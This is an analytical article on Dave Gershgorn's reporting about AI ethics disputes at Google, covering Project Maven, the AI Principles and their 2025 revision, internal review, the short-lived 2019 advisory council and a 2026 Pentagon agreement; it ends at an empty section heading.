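# Dave Gershgorn's reporting on AI ethics conflicts inside technology companies

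## Who Dave Gershgorn is and how Gershgorn covered company ethics

Dave Gershgorn is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) from 2016 to 2021, first for the business news site Quartz and then for OneZero, a technology publication owned by the blogging company Medium. In those years Google and its staff fought publicly over what its AI should do and who should have a say in it. In 2018 employees protested against Google's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to identify objects in drone footage, and the company responded with a set of AI Principles. In March 2019 Google announced an outside ethics council, which it dissolved nine days later. At the end of 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research group with Margaret Mitchell, left in a dispute over a research paper.

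Gershgorn was at Quartz for the Maven protest and the council, and at OneZero when Gebru left. Gershgorn had joined Quartz in August 2016 after working as assistant technology editor at *Popular Science*. Roush (2019), in *Quartz's Gershgorn hired by Medium to write for its tech publication*, reported the move to OneZero on 29 May 2019 and quoted Gershgorn's announcement: "I'm especially looking forward to covering where AI meets society and government." Gershgorn then went to Insider and covered Microsoft there, according to Talking Biz News, a site that tracks journalists' jobs. Ahmed (2021), in *Gershgorn swaps Insider for Wirecutter*, reported on 19 October 2021 that Gershgorn was joining the personal computer and networking team at Wirecutter, the product-review site of the *New York Times*. Gershgorn's years on the AI beat therefore ended well before some events that matter for judging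 the coverage, such as Google's rewriting of its principles in 2025.

### The beat and the forms of the work

Company ethics was a fairly small part of what Gershgorn wrote about. Nextgov, a news site on government technology that ran many of the Quartz pieces, has a page of twenty Gershgorn stories, and only one is about how Google checks its own AI. The rest range from electronic weapons for the US Navy to the Apple Watch. Route Fifty, which serves state and local officials, ran stories on California's replacement of cash bail with algorithms and on face scanning at Madison Square Garden. Government Executive ran one on a Secret Service test of facial recognition at the White House. These sites chose stories for people who work in government, so their lists probably overrepresent Gershgorn's coverage of the state. Even so, "where AI meets society and government" seems to describe work Gershgorn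 was already doing in 2018.

Much of Gershgorn's writing on Google consisted of short news reports on company announcements, such as Quartz's *Google created a 'responsible innovation team'*. Google published a blog post about a new process for reviewing its AI on 18 December 2018, and Gershgorn wrote it up the next day. The report spends two paragraphs explaining the purpose of the process and linking it to the Maven protest. It then lists the three reviewing groups, crediting the blog post, and gives Google's own count of the assessments it had made so far. Gershgorn quoted no critics or Google employees. The report explains quickly and clearly what Google said it would do, but gives readers very little to help them judge whether the reviewers would ever stop something the company badly wanted to sell. Gershgorn also mistakenly wrote that the Maven contract was with the Department of Homeland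 Security, when it was with the Defense Department.

Gershgorn did more original work in other stories, which started from public records. With Justin Rohrlich, a Quartz colleague, Gershgorn used federal contracting documents to report that the Drug Enforcement Administration and Immigration and Customs Enforcement were hiding surveillance cameras in streetlights. Another story drew on senators' questions to federal agencies about whether AI could break civil rights law. Public records are much more useful for covering governments, which have to publish much of what they buy, than for covering a company's ethics process, because no law requires Google to publish the minutes of an internal review. This may partly explain why the Google stories rely so heavily on what Google chose to announce.

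Gershgorn occasionally wrote essays that included an opinion. Gershgorn (2019) published *Tech giants are seeking help on AI ethics* on 30 March 2019, after a version ran in the weekend edition of Quartz's newsletter, the *Daily Brief*. Most of the essay reports who sat on Google's new council, what critics objected to, what Amazon was paying for, and that Google had declined to comment. At the end, Gershgorn argued that large technology companies have historically used legal loopholes and concentrated voting shares to keep rigid control of their operations, and wrote, "We should welcome them ceding a little power on AI ethics." Gershgorn added that the public should also watch closely how they do it. The opinion is mild but openly Gershgorn's own, unlike the phrases Gershgorn took from a Google blog post.

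### Republished stories and their headlines

Many readers saw these pieces outside Quartz. Defense One, Nextgov, Government Executive and Route Fifty republished them, often under their own headlines, which may not reflect what Gershgorn thought.

Gershgorn and Rohrlich wrote a story about companies offering AI to the US military that ran under two different headlines. Defense One called it "The Tech Companies That Are Eager to Sell AI to the Pentagon", and Nextgov called it "These Companies Are Pitching AI to the U.S. Military". The summary line beneath the headline is identical on both sites. "Eager" describes a motive while "pitching" describes a sales activity, so a reader who knew only the Defense One version might well think the reporters took a sharper view of the companies than the Nextgov version suggests.

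Section labels are also an unreliable guide to whether an article is reporting or commentary. Defense One filed Gershgorn's report on a California law against weak router passwords under "Ideas", which suggests commentary, while Nextgov filed the same report under "Cybersecurity".

A headline is therefore weak evidence of the reporter's opinion. In June 2018, Defense One ran Gershgorn's article on Google's AI Principles under the headline "Google’s New Ethics Rules Forbid Using Its AI for Weapons". "Forbid" is a strong word for a promise that a company makes to itself and can take back, but its use in the headline doesn't show how binding Gershgorn thought the rules were.

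Republication can also make one report look like two, though the second copy doesn't confirm anything in the first. Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* (2018) kept the Quartz headline and added a one-line summary, shortened from a sentence in the article, saying that individual programmers no longer had to decide alone whether a design was ethical. An editor evidently looked at the phrase "Department of Homeland Security", since someone changed it to "Homeland Security Department", but left the wrong department in.

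### Who broke the main stories

Other reporters broke the central stories about Google. Conger and Cameron (2018) revealed the company's part in Project Maven in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published on the technology site Gizmodo on 6 March 2018. Their sources were Google insiders who spoke anonymously after details of the project circulated on an internal mailing list the week before. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting* (2018) appeared the same day. It credited Gizmodo with the first report and added that the contract ran through ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company, an arrangement that hid Google's role from the public.

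The follow-up reporting also came largely from elsewhere. In April, Fortune (2018) credited Defense One with the news that Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, had told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles. This was Defense One's own reporting, not one of the Quartz pieces it republished. AI News credited Gizmodo with the report that about a dozen employees had resigned over Maven. The journalist Kate Conger was the guest who explained the affair on public radio, in On the Media's *Google Enlists*.

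A year later, Vox broke the news that Google had ended its advisory council. Google told Kelsey Piper on 4 April, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019), and Gizmodo's *Google Gives Up on AI Ethics (Board)* credited Piper with the story.

Gershgorn mostly explained and interpreted these conflicts. Reporters who had sources inside Google are better witnesses to what happened there in 2018 and 2019. Gershgorn's pieces are more useful as a record of how a specialist AI reporter understood Google's promises in the week the company made them, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

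### How Gershgorn saw the wider problem at the end of 2018

Gershgorn's fullest statement of that understanding in 2018 was a year-end review for Quartz, which Nextgov republished. Nextgov's *This Year the World Woke Up to the Problems with AI Everywhere* (2018) opens with three problems: AI easily becomes biased, "there’s no set code of ethics for the technology", and people can die when companies release research too soon. For Gershgorn, the central event of the year came in March, when one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

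A month-by-month list of thirteen items follows, and nine are about bias. They include *Gender Shades*, a paper in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found large gaps in facial recognition accuracy between white men and women of color, and a Reuters report on an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women. Several of the nine cover companies' efforts to address bias. Facebook, Google and IBM each released a tool for finding it, and Google said it had fixed the gendered pronouns in its translation service.

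Google appears on the list twice, both times as a company fixing a technical fault. The list omits Project Maven, the staff protest, the AI Principles, and the review process that Gershgorn had covered that same month.

It would be easy to make too much of this. A year-end list is a quick piece of work, and Gershgorn had reported on the principles in June, so ignorance cannot be the reason. But the explanation that surrounds the list points the same way as the omissions. Gershgorn called 2018 a turning point because "lawmakers and industry groups" had begun to worry less about science-fiction catastrophes and more about the harm that careless use of AI could do. Employees do not figure among the people who woke up. The closing quotation, from Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, treats ethics as a matter of good engineering. Chowdhury said that a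 quarter of companies had to overhaul their systems completely at least once a month because of bias, inconsistent results or plain uncertainty, and named the accumulated cost "ethical debt": a company that leaves ethics until late pays more to patch it in. (Gershgorn gave no source for the figure beyond Chowdhury, whose firm advises companies on exactly this.)

The employees' objections to Project Maven were about its customer and purpose, so software that labelled cars more accurately would not have addressed them. The project therefore doesn't fit well with this view, in which AI's problems come mainly from carelessness and a careful company can fix them.

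The AI Now Institute, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of AI, reviewed 2018 differently. Its *Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability* took the three words of its title as its themes, and "organizing" put collective action near the centre of the story. Gershgorn's March 2019 essay comes closer to that view, since it deals with voting shares, control and the ceding of power. In it Gershgorn asks who holds the power to decide, a question the December review had passed over. It is hard to tell from two pieces whether this was a change of mind or just the difference between a list and an essay.

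### Corporate self-governance and three questions for testing it

Corporate self-governance means that a company sets, applies and enforces limits on its own conduct without being legally required to. The idea had respectable defenders in 2018, including the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, whose *Google Is the Latest to Recognize Value of Adopting Ethical Standards* (2018) called the initiative of Google, Microsoft and others "prescient" at a time when public interest groups were calling for regulation. The remark can also be read less favorably, since a company that writes its own rules early may hope to avoid stricter ones from a legislature. Google was not unusual. Times Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019) described principles at Microsoft, a research fund at Amazon and a "chief ethical and human use" officer at Salesforce, and added that it was hard to find a well-known technology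 firm without something similar.

Google used written principles, internal review, outside advice and in-house ethics research to address AI ethics. The same three questions apply to each: who decides, who can see the decision, and who can overrule it? Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Times Republican bluntly that a company's chief executive ultimately decides.

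The main question about written principles is who decides what the words mean. Google published its AI Principles but applied them to particular contracts in private. It promised, for instance, not to assist surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked in *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles?* (2018) whether those norms meant a recognised set of human rights standards or merely what many countries already do, which includes spying on almost everyone else's citizens. The second reading would make the promise much weaker, and Google could choose between them. Google could also change the principles themselves, and Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that it did.

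Internal review moves the decision from a product team to a committee, but the committee still works for the company. An outsider needs to know whether the reviewers can block a profitable deal, whether anyone outside the company learns when they do, and which executive can overrule them. Google's figure of more than 100 assessments provides none of this information, and it doesn't show how many reviews ended in refusal.

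Companies use outside advisers because those advisers don't depend on them for a salary. But the advisers see only what the company shows them, and the company can ignore their recommendations. Rashida Richardson, then policy research director at the AI Now Institute, told MIT Technology Review that ethics boards achieve something only if they are "publicly accountable and have real oversight authority". The effectiveness of a council like Google's therefore depends on whether its members can publish their advice, whether the company has to respond to it, and who can close the council down.

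In-house ethics researchers have the best view of a company's AI systems because they work beside the people who build them. But the company decides whom to hire, how much to spend and, by reviewing papers before publication, what the public gets to read. Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) shows how little outsiders may be able to check. A year after promising to double its ethics staff, Google would not give figures for headcount or funding. Alex Hanna, who had left the team that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn’t happened", while Google's Marian Croak said the teams were still growing.

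None of the four devices gave ordinary employees a vote, yet employees came closest to overruling Google in these years. Fortune reported that more than 3,000 signed the letter against Maven, and Gizmodo reported that around 2,500 signed the one against a member of the advisory council. Their power depended on how much the company feared losing them or being embarrassed by them, and no written rule protected it. Hundreds of staff opposed another Pentagon contract in May 2026, but by then their leverage appeared limited, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

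## Written principles and internal review: Google after Project Maven

### The dispute over Maven

*Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Google confirmed its work on Project Maven on 6 March 2018, the day Gizmodo disclosed it. The company presented the contract as small and harmless. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the software "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Fortune (2018) repeated that defence in May, and Google's description of the contract as a test on unclassified images.

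Many employees were not persuaded, and by early April about 3,100 had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and keep the company out of "the business of war". The total later passed 4,000, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune published as *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Reuters reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations in a story that NDTV published as *Google Bars Uses of Its Artificial Intelligence Tech in Weapons*.

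On 1 June Diane Greene told the cloud division that Google would let the 18-month contract lapse in March 2019. The protesters had asked for more. Google kept working on Maven for nine more months, and it didn't promise to turn down other military AI contracts, according to people who described the decision to The Intercept.

Google executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Both figures could be true, since Google might have signed a small contract in the hope of a larger one, but the higher figure makes Maven hard to dismiss as a minor experiment. Google also saw the project as a step towards bigger military deals, according to Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, and was probably planning to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.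 The employees therefore seem to have cost Google a lot of potential revenue.

### Gershgorn's reading of the AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles six days after Greene's announcement. In an article for Quartz, Gershgorn gave his view of how much the rules would restrain the company.

Gershgorn summarised Google's ideal AI as socially beneficial, unbiased, tested for safety, accountable, private and scientifically rigorous. He wrote that everyone could agree on these traits, "with extremely flexible interpretations". Google's published wording supports this. In the three objectives on safety, accountability and privacy, Google used "appropriate" or "appropriately" five times, as in "appropriate human direction and control", without saying who decides what is appropriate. Pichai's post called the principles "concrete standards". Six months later Google described them as "intentionally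 high-level to allow flexibility", which is close to Gershgorn's point, although Google meant it as a virtue.

On harm, Gershgorn wrote that Google would still build a system that might hurt people if it believed the benefits outweighed the risks, and gave self-driving cars as an example. The actual clause is a little stricter, since it requires that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks and that Google add safety constraints. But Gershgorn was right that Google itself would judge whether the benefits were large enough.

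Gershgorn also wrote that Google would accept government contracts it believed wouldn't hurt people, "or at least will be beneficial enough to justify the harm". The main point is correct, since Google named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as work it would continue. The part about justifying harm is less precise than Google's principles, which allow benefits to be weighed against harm only in the general clause on harm. The clauses on weapons, surveillance and international law have no such exception, so on paper Google could not justify building a weapon by its benefits. Gershgorn seems to have recognised the difference, since he wrote elsewhere in the article that Google had "drawn a line in the sand" around the AI it would not develop.

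The article has two omissions that matter more than this. Gershgorn's summary covers only six of Google's seven objectives. The missing objective is the most useful for judging a military contract, since it commits Google to consider how easily a technology could be adapted to a harmful use, and whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool or building something custom. Gershgorn also didn't mention that Google could change the rules. Pichai wrote of "a willingness to adapt our approach" in his post, and Google's *AI Principles*, a PDF version of the same text, adds that the list of barred applications "may evolve".

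Like Gershgorn, Kelleher (2018) found the rules loose, in an article published the same day under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

### Would the principles have ruled out Maven?

Maven's basic task was to label objects in drone video, such as trucks and houses. Firstpost reported that the system could identify objects in around 38 categories and let the Defense Department track individuals as they came and went.

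The weapons clause covers technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury. Whether it covers labelling software, which is not itself a weapon, depends on what the labels are for. eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* reported that a Pentagon memo listed Maven's goals as reducing human labour in video analysis and producing more actionable intelligence. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon wanted to help analysts better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State.

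Suppose an analyst sees the label "truck", checks the picture and passes it to a commander, who orders a strike. The label helped, but Google could fairly argue that it did not help directly, because two people made decisions between the label and the strike. The same label might also be used to keep a convoy away from an ambush, so it is hard to call injury the principal purpose. The best counterargument rests on the word "implementation", which presumably refers to what the customer does with the software. If the Pentagon used the labels mainly to choose targets, the weapons clause would seem to apply, though Google might not know about that use. On balance, the clause probably permits the work.

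The surveillance clause looks more likely to rule out Maven, which was plainly surveillance. In internal emails that Gizmodo reviewed, an employee on the project described a "Google-earth-like" system for analysing drone footage in near real time. But the clause bars only surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had co-written an open letter against the contract, told Gizmodo that states dispute the norms on drone surveillance. He thought Maven raised issues that should have led Google to reject it, depending on how one read the qualification. The clause could also be read to permit Maven, on the grounds that surveillance can't violate a norm that isn't internationally accepted.

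Google told The Verge, whose June 2018 report TechYes copied, that it would likely not have joined Maven under its AI principles, even though they hypothetically permitted such a use. Yet Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, promised to finish the existing contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles", which implies that at least some Maven work could comply with them. Google's caution, more than the wording of the principles, would have kept it out of Maven, and a company can become less cautious without changing its principles.

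The rules can still be reasonably defended. Greene argued that AI was new and allowed unprecedented uses, so Google had needed general principles from the moment it considered the contract. General wording also stays relevant longer, since a precise ban on labelling drone video would not have covered the language models that Google later offered the Pentagon. Greene accepted that Google would lose certain government contracts because of the rules. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Gizmodo that they were well thought out in most respects and that, with a few caveats, other large companies should adopt similar ones. He also wanted an independent and transparent review of how Google applied them. Google employees disagreed about the rules, with one calling them "a hollow PR statement" and another a good start.

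### Other companies and the Pentagon

In November 2018, Defense One ran *The Tech Companies That Are Eager to Sell AI to the Pentagon*, by Gershgorn and Justin Rohrlich. The article used federal contracting data on a Maryland event where companies would give private demonstrations to military buyers. Forty-two businesses had expressed interest, including Intel, IBM, Oracle, General Electric and the defence company Raytheon. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were not on the list.

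The reporters warned that the list might be incomplete because the Defense Department hadn't answered their inquiry. A company could also miss a demonstration day without refusing military work. Bloomberg had reported in June that Amazon and Microsoft dominated cloud sales to the government, so their absence can hardly mean that they were avoiding government work.

The Maven team was one of the hosts. Five months after Google announced its departure, the team was looking for software that extracts information from images, and companies were eager to show it some. John Merrihew, a vice president at the AI contractor Veloxiti and an Army veteran, told Quartz he felt obligated to provide the technology. Google's refusal probably deprived the Pentagon of an unusually capable supplier and perhaps some time, but the technology was still available from other companies. The refusal made a larger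 difference to the employees who hadn't wanted to help build it, and it showed staff at other companies that a protest could work. Gershgorn and Rohrlich didn't draw this conclusion, although their opening sentence contrasts the workers' protests with the military's continued willingness to spend.

### Who reviews the products

Google set up a new review structure to apply its principles. In his December 2018 article for Nextgov and Quartz, which wrongly places the Maven contract with the Department of Homeland Security, Gershgorn confidently called this structure "where that policy actually gets implemented", although nobody outside Google had seen the process working.

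A responsible innovation team that included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical knowledge, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. According to Google's outline of the process, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, using earlier decisions as precedents. The executives, who have the most responsibility for the company's business, decide cases that might affect several products.

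Outsiders could see very little of Google's internal review process. Google said that it had done more than 100 reviews and that most cases had complied with its principles. It also said that it had modified some projects, such as research on visual speech recognition, and held back a few, such as a general-purpose facial recognition service. Gershgorn reported only the total and the facial recognition example.

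When Business Insider asked, Google confirmed that Dragonfly, its project to build a censored search engine for China, had not gone through the new review process. Google didn't immediately explain why, and it didn't name the executives in the review groups. There may be an innocent explanation, since Dragonfly was older than the process, but it was also one of the company's most disputed projects.

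Nobody outside Google could overrule the executives. The best evidence that review had some force is Google's claim, which it was still making in 2021, that it had declined to release facial recognition "despite potential business opportunities". Outsiders can at least check whether a product is on sale, but they can't check whether Google quietly approved a contract.

The responsible innovation team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Google's chatbot Bard. In January 2024 its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left the role and Google began to restructure the team, according to a Wired report summarised in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. About 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave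 no details. The public evidence doesn't show whether the move weakened the reviewers or only changed whom they reported to. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) described how Google was still applying its AI principles to its products and research, though the principles had changed by then.

### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven objectives with three broad aims, which it called bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which included its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

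Google explained the change in *Responsible AI*. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks. It also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments on AI that supports national security. Many people who worry about AI would accept some version of this argument. But Google never mentioned weapons in the post, so a reader who didn't know the 2018 rules would not have learned that it had dropped its weapons ban.

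In his June 2018 article, Gershgorn was right that Google could interpret its rules generously, but he missed the possibility that Google could delete them. In the revision, Google dropped the weapons and surveillance pledges, which he had presented as firm. It kept the weighing of benefits against risks, which he had identified as a loophole, and still promised to assess whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It also kept a commitment to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

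Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. The group said it was unclear how far Google had followed its old rules, but noted that workers could at least cite them when they objected to a project.

### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request,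 while OpenAI said it kept full discretion over its own.

Some 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, and the number later rose to about 1,000. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers asked Google to refuse all classified work, arguing that only this would guarantee that the company did not become associated with serious harm.

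Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. A spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Nolan noted that Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, and to the risks of refusing. The AI company Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With that many suppliers, the Pentagon would lose less from one company's refusal than it did from Google's in 2018, and the company would risk much greater punishment.

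The 2018 rules may not have stopped the agreement. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and a general-purpose model fits the weapons clause even less well than Maven's labelling software did. The old surveillance clause might have prohibited some lawful uses, but Google would have had to decide which norms counted and find out how the Pentagon was using the model, which it may have no way of doing on a classified network.

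Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, tried to get firmer limits into the contract. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, which Turner published as TurnTrout (2026), describes a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, directed it to senior policy staff, who by Turner's account did nothing with it before Google signed. Senior managers had previously insisted that Google wouldn't sign. This account comes from someone who resigned over the deal, and the managers may remember it differently. Turner also quoted Hassabis as saying "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with the removal of the weapons pledge.

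The staff had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had learned from the earlier protest and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If she is right, the Maven protest made the next one harder to organise.

Opposition continued after the signing. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign for union recognition in May. A Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, according to Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electricity grids, left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel,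 according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

Google told the BBC that month that it followed a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which included compliance with its AI Principles. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, also includes the view of Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had just left DeepMind. Google seemed to him to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and only a limited idea of how the Pentagon was deploying it.

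## Outside advice: Google's 2019 ethics council

Everyone who applied the AI Principles in 2018 worked for Google or its parent company. On 26 March 2019, Google announced that it would also take advice from outsiders, through its advisory council.

Google named the council's eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Five were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language technology researcher De Kai, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to discuss hard questions that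 arose under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

In its announcement, Google didn't give the council power to delay or stop a product, or to see one before its release. It described the council's job as "providing diverse perspectives to inform our work". It didn't say which internal documents members would receive, who would choose the cases, or whether anyone at Google had to respond to their advice. Google may have agreed to more in private terms with the members, but it would surely have mentioned a veto.

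Google also planned to publish a report summarising the discussions, so it would probably have controlled the main public record of them. Members could share general lessons in their own work. Irina Raicu, who directed the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings would change much. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, she said companies were developing and deploying AI too fast for quarterly advice.

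### Gershgorn's essay

Gershgorn's essay for Quartz appeared four days after the announcement. He starts with the harm that biased AI can do, citing a risk assessment algorithm widely used in US courtrooms that recommended harsher sentences for black people than for white people. He wrote that technology companies had begun to ask outsiders for help with such problems, but not always in the ways ethicists wanted.

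Google's council was the main example. Gershgorn thought boards like it could give underrepresented groups a rare chance to be heard, which made James a strange choice. James had spoken against the Equality Act, a bill to protect sexual orientation and gender identity under federal law, and Gershgorn wrote that such comments seemed to clash with Google's progressive image.

Gershgorn asked Bryson for an explanation, and she suggested that James's presence made Google's ethics oversight more appealing to Republicans and conservative groups. Bryson probably meant this at least partly as a defence, because she also told the Associated Press that political diversity on the council made sense, but a reader could easily take Gershgorn's paraphrase as an accusation.

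Gershgorn gives Gibbens one sentence, which mentions the drone company and a seat next to Donald Trump at a White House roundtable in 2017. It omits much of the background in the members' biographies, where Google (2019) described Gibbens as a former Air Force engineer who had done graduate research on drones and machine learning and had started a foundation concerned with digital ethics. James's biography lists long service in government and no work on technology, so a concern about expertise would apply much better to James than to Gibbens. The more obvious objection to Gibbens was that Google's staff had protested against military drone work only a year earlier, and Gershgorn didn't make that connection.

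Gershgorn also wrote that if James or others lobbied against including transgender people in datasets, the effects could "ripple through Google algorithms in subtle ways". He supported this with a finding by Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney that searches for "black" names like Latanya often brought up advertisements offering arrest records. He added that even the gender of a virtual assistant's voice might shape how a generation thinks about gender.

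Gershgorn then briefly covered Stanford's new AI institute and Amazon's $10 million grant with the National Science Foundation for fairness research. He closed by cautiously welcoming companies that give up some power over AI ethics.

### Could a council member have changed the data?

The conjecture about datasets is partly sound. A dataset is the collection of examples an AI system learns from, and a face recognition system trained on few examples of transgender people will tend to make more mistakes with them. Users might not notice the cause for years.

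But for James to bring this about, the council would have had to discuss datasets in one of its four meetings, James would have had to object, and Google would have had to instruct its engineers to act on the objection. Other members could have argued back, and Google could have ignored the whole council. Sweeney's finding shows that a search product can treat people differently by race without anyone lobbying an ethics council, so it doesn't support this part of the argument.

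Membership could have mattered in two ways that are more plausible. A company already afraid of conservative critics might have used James's objection as a reason to drop work it found politically awkward. Or the council might have failed to raise a problem because none of its members had experienced it. Gershgorn's remark about underrepresented groups being heard points towards this second possibility, which requires no lobbying. The essay would have been stronger if he had developed it.

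### The Stanford comparison

Gershgorn made a similar complaint about Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which launched on 18 March 2019 and planned to raise $1 billion. He cited a Quartz report from the previous week without describing it as his own, so it is safer to credit it to the publication.

Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* reported that the institute initially announced 121 faculty members, a majority of them male. More than 100 appeared to be white, leaving at most 20, or about one in six, who did not. The count relies on someone's judgement of other people's race, but the imbalance is too large for a few mistakes to explain. A Stanford spokesperson told Quartz that the institute had "a long way to go", that it would soon hire 20 more faculty members, and that fixing the problem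 would take years. Stanford also said that women made up 30% of the institute's leadership.

In the essay, Gershgorn went further, writing that Stanford had "excluded from its faculty any significant number of people of color". The figures show that the faculty included few people of colour, but not that Stanford had excluded them. Rumman Chowdhury, the Accenture executive Gershgorn had quoted in his review of 2018, made a more interesting complaint in the Stanford report. Women and people of colour had worked on AI ethics for years, and she feared that well-funded newcomers would erase their contributions.

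### The petition and the end of the council

Acquisti withdrew the weekend the essay appeared, writing on Twitter that the council was not "the right forum" for his work on fairness and inclusion. He declined to explain further, so it isn't clear whether he objected to James, the council's design or something else.

On the morning of Monday 1 April, a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. By 5.30 that afternoon, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). More than 2,400 employees eventually signed, O'Brien and Lerman reported in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* for the Associated Press.

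The petitioners had a stronger argument than the one about datasets. They cited James's tweets, including one against the Equality Act, and argued that by appointing her, Google had put closeness to power ahead of the welfare of immigrants and LGBTQ people. That charge doesn't depend on James having influence over products, because the appointment itself conferred respectability. An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI fails for exactly the groups that the Heritage Foundation's policies already aim to harm. The petitioners wanted Google to "place representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making". Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who signed, said staff had been asking for something like this and Google had done the opposite, as Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’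 Views Off A.I. Council*.

There was a reasonable case for including conservatives. Google's products affect people of every political view, and a council drawn from one side would have struggled to persuade the other that its advice was fair. Bryson, a self-described liberal, didn't believe the council was just for show: "I just don't think Google is that stupid." Bryson also thought Google worried about liability, which gave it a practical interest in showing that it had tried to build products properly. The Heritage Foundation did not respond to Fortune or the Associated Press.

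This argument supports having a conservative on the council more clearly than it supports having James. The employee who helped draft the letter made that distinction, calling James "more than just a conservative voice" and accusing James of denying that trans people exist. Google could have explained what James would contribute, but it never published its criteria for choosing members. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have picked James and Gibbens to appease right-wing critics, and noted that Pichai had met Trump at about the time of the announcement. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish Google's motive.

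On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement, saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that it was ending the council and would find other ways to get outside opinions. The petitioners had asked Google to remove one member, James, and by ending the whole council Google avoided choosing publicly between James and its staff. Google didn't mention James or the petition in the note, and it didn't admit any mistake in how it had set up the council.

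### Membership and authority

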